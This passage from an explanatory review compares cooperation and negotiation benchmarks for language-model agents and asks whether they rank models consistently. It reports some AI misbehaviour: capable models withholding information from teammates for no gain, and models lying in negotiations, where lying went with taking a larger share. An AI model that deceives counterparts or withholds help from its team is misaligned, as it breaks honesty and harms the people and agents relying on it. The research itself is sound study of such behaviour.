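| Qwen 72B | 0 of 15 | 1.8 months | 24.0 | 32.4% |
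| Llama 3 8B | 0 of 15 | 1.0 month | 20.0 | 20.0% |

The other six models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 months. A catch of 20 tons per agent is a fifth of a full lake, so groups with that result emptied the lake in the first month. This floor effect covers more than half of the models. The three leading models are one run apart, and ranking by catch puts GPT-4 Turbo ahead of Claude 3 Opus. The test could reliably tell the leading group from the bottom one, but it could not do much more than that.

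Even two scores from the same runs, over-usage and survival time, rank the models differently. Llama 3 8B ranks third best on over-usage, ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although its groups never got past the first month. Over-usage is the share of harvests that exceed the limit, so if one of five agents exceeds it in a group's only month, the group scores 20 per cent. Qwen 110B ranks last on over-usage but fourth on survival time. Across the thirteen models, the rank correlation (ρ) between the two scores is about 0.54.

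### Why the lake collapsed

Piatti and colleagues think most of the models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. To test this, they gave each model four sets of 150 questions about the scenarios. One set covered the basic rules, and another asked for a single agent's harvest with no group discussion. The other two asked for the sustainable amount, one stating that everyone would harvest equally and the other leaving the model to guess what the others would do. Scores on each set predicted survival time across models, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.69 and 0.92.

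These figures support the proxy account, in which a third factor such as ability produces the ranking. But the questions use the lake's rules, so the figures show that survival correlates with understanding this task, not that it correlates with general ability. The fit also looks better than it would among only the models that can sustain the lake, because many models are at the floor.

A second experiment added a reminder to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody did that?" Average survival rose by 4 months. But the reminder included the sustainable amount, so an agent could have lasted longer by using that number without thinking about the others. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a later study of coordination between agents, leaves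 the reminder out because it supplies the reasoning from outside the agent.

Discussion also reduced over-usage, which rose by 22 per cent when the researchers removed the discussion step for the four models that had survived in more than 10 per cent of runs. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount.

All these groups consisted of copies of one model, so they don't show how a model copes with a selfish outsider. Piatti and colleagues tested that only with GPT-4o, by adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit to a group that had already fished for three months. The survival rate fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5, and catches became much less equal. A ranking based on groups of copies could therefore differ from one based on mixed groups, though an experiment with a single model can't show whether it would.

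### Later versions of the test

The models in the 2024 ranking are now old, and newer GovSim results don't extend it directly because researchers keep changing the test. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) stays close to the original, with five copies of one model, the same three scenarios and the universalization reminder. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in groups of three or five, connects the agents in different patterns, and combines several GovSim scores into one weighted number. Low over-usage has a large weight in that number, which matters because the over-usage measure was favorable to Llama 3 8B. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds self-government by the agents.

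*Theory of Scene* removes the discussion as well as the reminder. It also instructs each agent to maximise its own long-run harvest, whereas Piatti and colleagues worded their instructions to avoid prompting either greed or cooperation. The published survival figures are not comparable either, because the two papers define survival differently. *Theory of Scene* reports the number of months the resource lasted as a percentage of twelve, so GPT-4o's 9.3 months would count as 78 per cent survival, compared with 53 per cent in the original. A model that always empties the lake in the first month would score 8 per cent under *Theory of Scene*'s definition and 0 under the original one.

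The setup in Willis and colleagues' study is even less like GovSim, because the agents never talk and follow strategies that the models wrote in advance, some selfish and some collective. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games: a public goods game, a common-pool game, and a collective risk game in which the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. The groups' total earnings differed substantially between models.

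They also measured how far apart each model's selfish and collective strategies were, by running every strategy against all 5,461 sequences of moves that three opponents could produce in up to six rounds. Gemini's two kinds of strategy were the most alike in all three games. The same one of three models would have the smallest gap in every game by luck one time in nine, so this is slight evidence of a stable trait. That trait would be how strongly a model responds to being told to act selfishly or collectively, which is not the same as how cooperative it is. For Claude and Gemini, the selfish and collective strategies were much closer together in the common-pool game than in the other two, so the choice of game affects this measure as well.

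In a simulated population where users copied the model and attitude of higher earners, selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups, and earnings there were low. Once that happened, how models rank in groups of their own copies would matter little.

### Six group games for open models

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, ran the broadest comparison of group games. It covers 41 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Their statistical analysis of the games covers 35 of the models. By default, ten players form two groups of five, and each model plays each game 50 times against its own copies. The six games are:

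- Weakest-Link: each player picks an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort among all ten players, minus their own effort.
- Common pool: each player takes 0 to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. The program triples what is left and divides it among all ten players.
- Common pool with sanctions: after the harvest, players can also spend tokens to fine members of their own group. Each token spent costs the target two.
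- Collective risk: in each of ten rounds, players receive 10 tokens and decide how many to contribute. If the total reaches 100, everyone keeps what they saved. Otherwise there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses everything.
- O-Ring: each player takes 0 to 10 units from a shared stock of 200 and pays a point for each. A player's quality is the number of units divided by 10. A group's output is 1,000 times the share of the stock left over, times the five members' qualities multiplied together. If both groups produce at least 50, every player receives 20 points. The name refers to the faulty part that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.
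- Public goods: each player divides 10 tokens between keeping them, a group pool (doubled and shared by the five group members) and a global pool (multiplied by 1.5 and shared by all ten).

The next table shows the results of these rules when ten players all make the same choice. The last column shows the result if every player answers 10 in every game.

| Game | Points each in the selfish equilibrium | Points each in the best joint outcome | Points each if everyone answers 10 |
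|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | 0 (effort 0) | 10 (effort 10) | 10 |
| Common pool | 10 (take 10) | 30 (take nothing) | 10 |
| Common pool with sanctions | 10 (take 10, no fines) | 30 (take nothing) | 10 |
| Collective risk | 50 on average (contribute nothing) | 90 (contribute 1 per round) | 0 |
| O-Ring | 0 (take nothing) | 14 (take 6) | 10 |
| Public goods | 10 (keep everything) | 20 (all to the group pool) | 20 |

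In the common pool, a player who takes a token gains 1 point and loses only 0.3 of a point because the shared pool shrinks, so taking is always tempting. In Weakest-Link, players have no such temptation once everyone chooses 10, because a player who drops to 9 earns 9 points instead of 10. Any effort level that all players share is an equilibrium, and zero is the safest. Like the stag hunt, the game therefore tests whether players trust each other to choose high effort.

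In O-Ring, the best choice is in the middle of the range. If everyone takes 6 units, each group produces about 54 and just clears the threshold. If everyone takes 5, output is only about 23, and all ten players have paid 5 points for nothing. Taking more than 6 wastes points. Collective risk also punishes excess, since the group needs only 100 of the 1,000 tokens it receives. (Kumar and colleagues give the fair contribution as 1.25 tokens per round, which fits eight players. With ten, it is 1.)

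The share of play within 20 per cent of the Pareto optimum was 64 per cent in Weakest-Link, 17 per cent in collective risk, 3 per cent in the common pool with sanctions, and under 1 per cent in the plain common pool. These must be shares of simulations, not models, since one model out of 41 would already be 2.4 per cent. In the common pool, being near the optimum means taking 2 tokens or fewer, which almost no group did, so the models' scores on that measure would be bunched near zero. The average number of tokens taken still separates the models.

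Kumar and colleagues also fitted one regression to 87,475 simulations, scoring play 0 at the Pareto optimum and 1 at the Nash equilibrium. A tenfold increase in model size moved play 0.051 towards the optimum. Play by the most cooperative model family, OLMo, was about 0.18 closer to the optimum than play by the least cooperative families, while play in the easiest game was 0.54 closer than in the hardest. Asking models to consider what the other players would do moved play 0.038 towards the optimum. Versions that reason at length before answering played 0.029 further from the optimum, in line with other findings that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games.

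The game mattered far more than the model. The regression assumes that model size has the same effect in every game. If larger models were more cooperative in one game and less cooperative in another, the single coefficient would average the two effects and hide the reversal in ranking.

### Answering 10 to everything

The models' average choices suggest such a reversal. Kumar and colleagues name three models that tend towards extreme answers (Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 1B) and three larger ones that play more moderately (OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 14B).

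| Average choice, from 0 to 10 | Three small models | Three larger models | Best joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in Weakest-Link | 9.9 to 10.0 | 6.1 to 9.5 | 10 |
| Tokens taken from the common pool | 9.5 to 10.0 | 4.1 to 5.3 | 0 |
| Contribution per round in collective risk | 8.7 to 9.8 | 1.0 to 2.1 | about 1 |

Weakest-Link alone would rank the three small models as the most cooperative of the six, because they put in nearly the maximum effort, but the common pool alone would rank them as the most selfish, because they harvested nearly the maximum. Whatever the order within each group of three, ρ between the two rankings is between -0.54 and -1. Kumar and colleagues chose these six models as examples, so the correlation across all their models could be much weaker.

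The simplest explanation is that the small models choose a high number whatever it stands for. A generous group might give 9 tokens a round in the collective-risk game to be safe, even though this leaves each player with 10 tokens at the end instead of 90, but it would not also empty the common pool. A selfish group would not give that much in the collective-risk game. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish between the games and default to extreme strategies.

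A model's fixed preference for certain numbers is an answering habit of the kind Campbell and Fiske worried about. In all six games, a player reads a few rules and replies with a whole number, usually up to 10, so any such preference carries over from game to game. It raises the correlation between two games when a high number is cooperative in both, as in Weakest-Link and the public goods game, and lowers it when a high number is cooperative in only one. The sign of the correlation would then depend more on how the researchers set up the scale than on the models.

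Psychologists reverse the wording of half the questions in a questionnaire to correct for people who agree with everything. The equivalent here would be to ask how many tokens a player leaves in the common pool, from 0 to 10. If a small model then left 9 or 10, its apparent selfishness would have been a habit of choosing high numbers. Kumar and colleagues tested a second wording of their prompts and found no difference in average play (0.003, with an interval from -0.004 to 0.010). But the second wording kept the meaning of the numbers, so the test could not detect this habit. The average over all models can also stay the same while individual models change rank.

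A preference for large numbers may affect other commons tests. In GovSim, an agent that names a large number empties the lake in the first month, and many small models did this. The four sets of questions suggest that the models failed partly because they didn't understand the rules. But a model that prefers large numbers would also get many of those questions wrong, so the questions can't separate the two causes.

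Noise is a less likely explanation, because Kumar and colleagues ran 50 simulations and found that about 20 give a stable estimate of a model's average choice.

### Do the games predict teamwork?

Kumar and colleagues then gave the models a task closer to real work. Four teams, each with two or three agents running the same model, worked in sequence on a dataset. The first team prepared the data, the second built statistical models, the third evaluated them, and the fourth wrote a scientific report. All four shared a budget of $0.50 to $10, and if they spent it too early, the report stayed unfinished. The data came from four invented research problems, in ecology, fault detection, medicine and mapping, so the correct findings were known.

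Across 17,388 runs, another language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, graded each report on completeness, quality (sound methods and specific results) and accuracy. A second grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, agreed closely with it on quality and completeness (correlations of 0.88 and 0.83) but less on accuracy (0.59). On 50 reports that two human experts also graded, GPT-5.4 Mini's grades differed from the experts' by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

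The next table shows how a model's average choice in each game predicted the grades, which run from 0 to 1. Each number is the predicted change in grade when that average rises by one standard deviation and the other measures stay the same.

| Choice in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link: effort | +0.019 | -0.039 | -0.096 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | -0.023 |
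| O-Ring: units taken | -0.023 | -0.162 | -0.232 |
| Common pool: tokens taken | -0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common pool with sanctions: tokens taken | +0.020 | -0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: contribution to the group pool | -0.052 | +0.151 | -0.268 |

The coefficients in the table don't fit the idea that a general cooperative disposition makes for good teamwork. If it did, models that put in more effort and contributed more should have written better reports, and models that took more from the common pool should have written worse ones. Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote higher-quality but less accurate and less complete reports. Effort in Weakest-Link went with slightly better accuracy but worse quality and completeness. Only O-Ring has clearly negative coefficients for all three measures, and it is hard to interpret because taking units costs the player but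 is necessary for the team. Taking 4 units is too few for the team, while taking 10 wastes the shared stock. Kumar and colleagues interpret the result as a reward for conserving resources. It might also reflect a habit of choosing high numbers, which was typical of small models, although the analysis does hold model size constant.

### Opposite signs for nearly the same choice

The two largest numbers in the table are for the common-pool games. Taking more from the plain common pool predicts much higher quality (+0.651), while taking more from the pool with sanctions predicts much lower quality (-0.520). The only difference between the games is that players in the second can fine group members after harvesting.

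One explanation is that the two games measure different traits. The two coefficients are almost equivalent to a single weight of about 0.59 on the difference between the two harvests, measured in standard deviations. On this reading, reports were better when a model took a lot from the unregulated pool and relatively little once others could fine it. Kumar and colleagues describe this pattern as sensitivity to institutions, and suggest that models which draw heavily on resources also produce more output at each stage of the work. A model sensitive to institutions might suit an organisation with clear rules, but could not be identified from either harvest alone.

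The other explanation is statistical. When two predictors are closely correlated, a regression can give them large coefficients with opposite signs even if both correlate with the outcome in the same direction. Suppose the two harvests correlated 0.9 with each other, and 0.3 and 0.2 with report quality. The standardized coefficients would be (0.3 − 0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.9²), or 0.63, for the first harvest and (0.2 − 0.9 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.9²), or −0.37, for the second. Taking more would go with better reports in both games, and the second coefficient would be negative only because the harvests correlate with each other.

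The correlation between the two harvests would help decide between these readings, but Kumar and colleagues publish no table of correlations between the games. Such a table would also be the most direct evidence on whether the six games rank models alike. Other researchers could produce one from the paper's released code and data.

The available evidence favours overlap, at least as a large part of the explanation. A coefficient of 0.651 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be an enormous effect for a difference of one standard deviation in a simple game. The coefficients are also unstable. A version of the regression with 34 models and fewer controls for ability gave the same signs for quality (+0.827 and -0.632), but several other signs changed. The coefficient of completeness for the harvest under sanctions was -0.578 in that version and is +0.311 in the one with 41 models. For Weakest-Link effort,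 the coefficient of completeness went from +0.150 to -0.096, and that of quality from +0.091 to -0.039. If a trait helped a team finish its work, its coefficient would be unlikely to turn negative after the addition of seven models and another control.

The prompts may also have contributed. In the appendix, the prompt for the plain common pool divides the remaining tokens among 10 players, and the prompt for the version with sanctions divides them among 8. If the models saw those numbers, the option to fine was not the only difference between the two games.

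The paper's confidence intervals are narrow (0.597 to 0.705 for the larger coefficient) but probably understate the uncertainty. The regression treats 3,473 combinations of model and test condition as separate observations, but a model's choices in the games are the same in all its conditions, so each game measure has only 41 different values, from 12 model families. The regression uses these values to estimate the effects of six games and five measures of ability and model type. The number of conditions also varies widely between models. One small Granite model has 179, and the largest Gemma 4 model has 6.

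Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is a distinct property of a model that general ability doesn't fully explain. Their controls for instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics make it harder to attribute every association to ability. But the six remaining measures predict teamwork in different directions, which fits separate traits or overlapping predictors better than one disposition. The teams' conversations don't support a single disposition either, because models that played closer to the joint optimum in the games did not use significantly more cooperative language with their teammates.

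### When helping costs nothing

In all these tests, a low score can mean that a model was unwilling to cooperate or that it didn't know how. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate the two by removing the dilemma. Their agents take turns, lose nothing by sharing information with teammates, and are explicitly told to maximise the group's revenue, so helping is always the best choice.

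OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Ability did not predict cooperation across the eight models in the study, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. In GovSim, more capable models did better, and the same would be expected here if cooperation scores simply reflected general ability.

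To find out why the groups fell short, Yadav and colleagues had a program take over one side of the agents' communication. Sharing information requires one agent to send it and another to ask for it and use it. If the group still does badly when the program does all the sending, the models must be failing to ask for what they need or to act on it. If the result improves sharply, the models had been withholding information. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. According to the plain-language summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, some behaved as if they were haggling or competing.

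Step-by-step instructions for communicating roughly doubled the performance of the models that had struggled to act competently, while a small reward for sharing worked for the models that had been withholding. This is good evidence that the two problems are real and separate, because the same fix should have helped both groups if they shared a single underlying weakness.

Two models can get the same low score on a group test because one misunderstands the rules and the other chooses not to share. They need different fixes, and a change in the test could easily alter which one ranks higher. Clearer rules in the prompt would lift the confused model above the other, while a bonus for sharing would do the reverse. In GovSim, a reminder of the sustainable harvest helped many groups avoid collapse. That reminder would help a model that couldn't do the arithmetic, but it gives no new reason for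 restraint to a model that understood the limit and chose to empty the lake.

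## Bargaining and negotiation

The agents in GovSim could talk, but each chose its own harvest. In a negotiation, by contrast, neither side gains anything unless both accept the same terms. A benchmark can score the joint surplus or each model's own gain, and these two scores can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Two rankings from the same deals

In the earlier example, the buyer gets 8 points for early delivery and 2 for late payment, while the seller gets 8 for early payment and 2 for late delivery. Each side knows only its own values, and without a deal both get nothing.

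Suppose model A discloses which date is worth more points to it and proposes a trade. Model B claims that both are worth the same and never concedes more than half of either. Two copies of A trade early delivery for early payment and get 8 points each. Two copies of B meet halfway on both dates and get 5 each. If B is the buyer and A the seller, B takes the early delivery that A offers but concedes only half of the payment date. B gets 8 + 1 = 9 points and A gets 4. The scores are the same if they swap roles.

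| Negotiators | Points for A | Points for B | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of A | 8 each | – | 16 |
| Two copies of B | – | 5 each | 10 |
| A and B | 4 | 9 | 13 |

A ranks first by joint surplus in self-play, and B ranks first by its own points in cross-play.

Some benchmarks use a third score, the share of the joint surplus that a model takes. This score can also rank outcomes differently from points. If the two sides meet halfway on delivery and the buyer gets late payment, the buyer earns 6 points and the seller 1, so the buyer's share is 86 per cent. In the trade that gives both sides 8 points, the buyer earns 2 points more but its share is only 50 per cent.

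None of these scores directly measures a cooperative disposition. Even a selfish negotiator would make the trade, because it prefers 8 points to 5. But A must be able to spot the trade and be willing to reveal its priorities to someone who may exploit them.

### Joint surplus in PieArena

Early negotiation benchmarks for chatbots compared few models; NegotiationArena (Bianchi et al., 2024) covered four. PieArena (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) tested 13 and scored them both ways, so the two rankings can be compared.

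The scenarios are adapted from negotiation courses for business students. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each knows its own payoffs and walk-away value (what it gets if the talks fail) but not the other side's. Joint surplus is the total the two sides gain above their walk-away values, reported as a percentage of the maximum the scenario allows.

The 13 models come from an initial list of 326, plus some newer ones. Each had to complete a valid deal in one scenario and walk away every time in another, where the buyer insists on using a site freely and the seller insists on preserving its current use. This screening removed many weak negotiators and left a narrower range of models, which tends to lower any correlation between rankings.

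In the test of joint surplus, each model negotiated a job offer 20 times against a copy of itself. The terms included salary, bonus, start date, location and job assignment. For comparison, 23 pairs of business students negotiated the same offer and averaged 87.4 per cent of the maximum joint surplus.

In base mode, which uses the models as their developers supply them, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created significantly more value than the students. Six models created significantly less: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, ERNIE 4.5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers then added scaffolding, which makes a model track what the other side seems to want and plan its goals for each round. With scaffolding, no model did significantly worse than the students, and five did significantly better.

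The averages may overstate how far some models caught up, because they cover only runs that ended in a verified agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached one in all 20 attempts without scaffolding, but in only 12 of 20 with it. Its average joint surplus rose from 75 to 86 per cent with scaffolding, but would have fallen to 52 per cent if the eight missing runs counted as zero. Some of those eight may have been formatting errors rather than failed talks, but a ranking by joint surplus depends on how it counts them.

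The gains from scaffolding suggest that low scores in base mode came at least partly from a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80 per cent with little variation between runs, so its copies consistently settled on similar, rather wasteful deals. When it had to track its counterpart's preferences, its average rose to 90 per cent. Arithmetic seems to matter too. Zhu and colleagues found that the rate at which models calculated their payoffs correctly in multi-issue talks ranged from 5.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 100 per cent for GPT-5.2. Across twelve of the models, this accuracy correlates more strongly with joint surplus (ρ = 0.63) than with the share a model took from other models (ρ = 0.22).

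### The same models against each other

For the competitive ranking, every model negotiated with every other model in three scenarios. The first is another job offer, similar to the earlier one. In the second, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm and is much more optimistic than the firm that regulators will approve it. Both can gain from a bonus payable on approval, because the inventor expects it to be worth more than the firm expects to pay. The third is haggling over the price of a repair job, where any deal divides a fixed sum.

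Zhu and colleagues ranked the models by the share of the joint surplus each took, after adjusting for who spoke first and which role had the advantage. The next table shows the base-mode results.

| Model | Joint surplus with its copy | Rank by joint surplus | Rank by share, job offer | Rank by share, licence | Rank by share, price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
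| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 4 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 90.2% | 5 | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2% | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.2% | 8 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4% | 9 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 10 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 11 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| o4-mini | 78.0% | 12 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
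| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 13 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 is eleventh by joint surplus but first by share in the job offer. It isn't simply a hard bargainer like model B, because it is also eleventh in price haggling, where hard bargaining should help most. Zhu and colleagues don't report how far the two kinds of ranking agree, but their published figures give these correlations:

| Rankings compared | ρ, base mode | ρ, with scaffolding |
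|---|---|---|
| Joint surplus, and share in all three scenarios | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Joint surplus, and share in the job offer and licence together | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Joint surplus, and share in price haggling | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Share in the job offer, and share in the licence | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Share in the job offer, and share in price haggling | -0.10 | 0.16 |
| Share in the licence, and share in price haggling | 0.24 | 0.41 |

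With 13 models, ρ has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none of the base-mode correlations does. The correlation of 0.16 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about -0.42 to 0.66.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain such a low figure. Ranking models by joint surplus gives nearly the same order in base mode and with scaffolding (ρ = 0.87), and the ranking by share in the job offer and licence is also fairly stable (0.64). If those figures are taken as reliabilities, two tests of the same thing would correlate at about √(0.87 × 0.64), or 0.75, above the top of the interval.

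The cause of the disagreement is harder to identify. The joint-surplus ranking comes from one scenario in self-play and the share ranking from other scenarios in cross-play, so the score, the opponent and the scenario all change at once. In the last three rows of the table, only the scenario changes. The rankings still barely agree in base mode, so a model's results in price haggling are almost no help in predicting how it would do in a job negotiation.

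Scaffolding raises the agreement between joint surplus and the other multi-issue ranking to 0.80, perhaps because models that use the scaffolding well find more trades with their copies and also get better deals for themselves from other models. The interval is still wide, roughly 0.45 to 0.94. The rankings could also agree because every negotiation now depends on how well a model follows the same extra instructions. Agreement between joint surplus and price haggling, which offers no trades to find, hardly improved.

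### Lies, reputation and winning

Zhu and colleagues also had other language models judge how often each side lied and what reputation it would earn, without telling them who was negotiating, and checked these judgements against human ones. Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, the side that lied more tended to take a larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lie rates. The side with the better reputation tended to take a smaller share, by about 1.8 points for each standard deviation.

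This trade-off between being a pleasant partner and winning is small, and it doesn't hold consistently in the models' averages. For example, GPT-5 took the largest average share in base mode and had the second-best reputation. Grok 4 lied in about 11 per cent of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in about 40 per cent, yet their skill ratings across the three scenarios were almost identical. Ranking the models by honesty would therefore give another different order.

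GPT-5's share of the surplus against human opponents also varied by scenario. It took 60.3 per cent when haggling with business students over the price of a property, but 46.2 per cent in a job negotiation, where its slight disadvantage was not significant. The students in the job negotiation had just been coached on how to negotiate several issues at once, and GPT-5 used scaffolding, so the difference can't be attributed to the scenario alone.

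### Skill that carries over between games

The low agreement between PieArena's scenarios contrasts with *GENSTRAT*, where rankings carry over well from one game to another. Twelve models played 50 program-generated betting games, so they could not have memorised them. The games resemble small variants of poker and are zero-sum, so the players cannot create joint surplus. The leaderboard is based on each model's margin, the chips it gains minus the chips its opponent gains.

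Ten models also played six new kinds of game built with the same software: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation over a contract. The models' ranking in each game was similar to their ranking on the betting leaderboard, with ρ between 0.66 and 0.88. Pooling the six games raised ρ to 0.95.

A higher figure for the pooled games is what one would expect if a single ability ran through all of them. Suppose each game correlates 0.77 with that ability, the middle of the reported range, and the games have nothing else in common. The correlation between the ability and the average of six games is then

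√6 × 0.77 / √(1 + 5 × 0.77²) = 0.95.

Averaging across games cancels what is specific to each game and leaves what they share. The calculation assumes that the leaderboard measures the ability perfectly and ignores the difference between ranks and scores, so the exact match is partly luck.

The games are very unlikely to share a tendency to cooperate, since the betting games offer no chance to do so. The margin in the negotiation also doesn't show whether the two sides cooperated. In the example of the two dates, the trade that gives both sides 8 points has a margin of zero, and so does walking away without a deal. The deal that gives B 9 points and A 4 has a margin of 5 in B's favour, and so does the deal that gives B 6 and A 1. A model therefore ranks high in the negotiation by ending up with more points than the other side, regardless of how many points the deal creates in total.

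Matches against perfect play also point to skill. The researchers computed the equilibrium strategy for 27 of the betting games and had ten models play against it. The five frontier models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Ruthlessness alone would give a player no advantage in these matches, because an equilibrium strategy cannot be exploited.

General quality as users perceive it does not fully explain this skill either. LMArena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's votes on their replies. With LMArena scores held constant, the partial correlation between the betting leaderboard and the six new games was still 0.90. But with only ten models, the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00, and votes on chat replies are a rough measure of the ability to reason through a game.

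Rankings carry over in *GENSTRAT* but not in PieArena, probably in part because *GENSTRAT* covers a wider range of models. Its leaderboard runs from GPT-6 Astra, which gains 0.72 chips per game, to Llama 3.3 70B, which loses 2.56, and a gap that large will show up in almost any game. PieArena's screening removed many weak models. The formats also differ. *GENSTRAT* builds every game with the same software, whereas PieArena's negotiators write free-form messages and can lie, stall or persuade. Strategic skill may affect the outcome of a game with defined moves more than the outcome of a conversation.

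### Whether cooperative models demand less

Neither study measures how often its models cooperate in social dilemmas. But Affonso's 38-game battery includes both ten cooperation games and three negotiation games. The negotiation games are a Nash demand game with 100 tokens to divide, a game in which players alternate offers while the sum shrinks, and a negotiation over three issues.

When models played each other, their demand ratios (the shares they claimed) were between 0.32 and 0.51 regardless of their cooperation rates. Affonso notes that a model with a 70 per cent cooperation rate doesn't demand less, and infers that cooperative disposition and aggressiveness in negotiating are independent.

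The evidence for this is thin. Affonso reports only the range of demand ratios, not their correlation with cooperation rates, and the same range is compatible with any ordering of the models. For example, if demands fell as cooperation rose, from 0.51 for GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, to 0.32 for the most cooperative, ρ would be -1 and the reported range would be the same.

The comparison also leaves out the large Claude models, which cooperate about 70 per cent of the time, because they played only against programs. Of the sixteen models that did play one another, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated most, at 56.8 per cent. Even if Affonso had reported a ρ of exactly zero, the confidence interval for sixteen models would run from about -0.5 to 0.5, so a substantial correlation in either direction would still be possible.

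When models demand similar amounts, it is also harder to detect any link between their demands and how cooperative they are. Half is an obvious claim in a game where two players divide a sum, and a model that claims much more risks getting nothing. A selfish model may therefore claim about as much as a cooperative one, because it expects its opponent to ask for half.

Affonso's figures for developers suggest that more cooperative models bargain more gently. Anthropic's models, which on average cooperate the most, offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum in the ultimatum game and claim 32 to 41 per cent in the Nash demand game. OpenAI's newest models, which include the least cooperative in the battery, offer less and claim more. This fits the British study of human players, where returning cooperation correlated 0.49 with the size of a person's ultimatum offer.

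This comparison is inconclusive because it covers only two developers, which can differ in many ways besides cooperativeness, and gives no figures for individual models. Ultimatum offers can also be selfish, since a proposer who fears a refusal will offer close to half whether or not it cares about fairness. The battery includes the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse, so comparing a model's offers in the two games would help distinguish fairness from fear of refusal.

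Modest claims can reduce a pair's total payoff in the Nash demand game. If two models each claim 41 of 100 tokens, 18 go unclaimed. If each claims 32, 36 go unclaimed, and if each claims 50, none do. A benchmark that treated low demands as cooperative would therefore rank the model that claims 32 first of the three, while one that scored joint surplus in self-play would rank it last.

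## The same games with changed conditions

PieArena's scenarios differ in their roles, subject and number of issues, so it is hard to say which difference changes the ranking. Researchers can isolate a cause by keeping the models and the game the same and changing one feature of the test. If rewording a prisoner's dilemma changes the order of the models, there is no reason to expect a prisoner's dilemma and a fishery game to produce the same ranking.

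A change of wording can shift how much models cooperate without changing their ranking. If every model cooperates 20 points more under friendlier wording, a buyer still picks the same model. The papers mostly don't report how much the ranking changed, so the ρ values below are calculated from their tables.

### The size and language of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change its equilibria, because a player who prefers 5 points to 3 also prefers 50 to 30. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of the payoffs, which should be irrelevant, affects how often models cooperate.

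Each of five models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The researchers presented the game as a criminal interrogation, told each player the number of rounds and asked it to keep its total penalty low. At baseline, the penalty is 2 each if both players cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and used prompts in five languages. Each model played 40 games for every combination of factor and language, which makes 10,000 games across the five models. The table shows cooperation rates at six of the factors.

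| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 69.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 49.4% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 54.0% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.7% | 40.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 65.4% | 86.5% |

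Grok ranks last at the smallest factor and first at the baseline, while Claude barely moves. Han and colleagues correlated cooperation rates across the ten factors for every pair of models. Six of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was -0.10. GPT and Grok were positively correlated (0.85), while Qwen was negatively correlated with both (-0.72 and -0.71).

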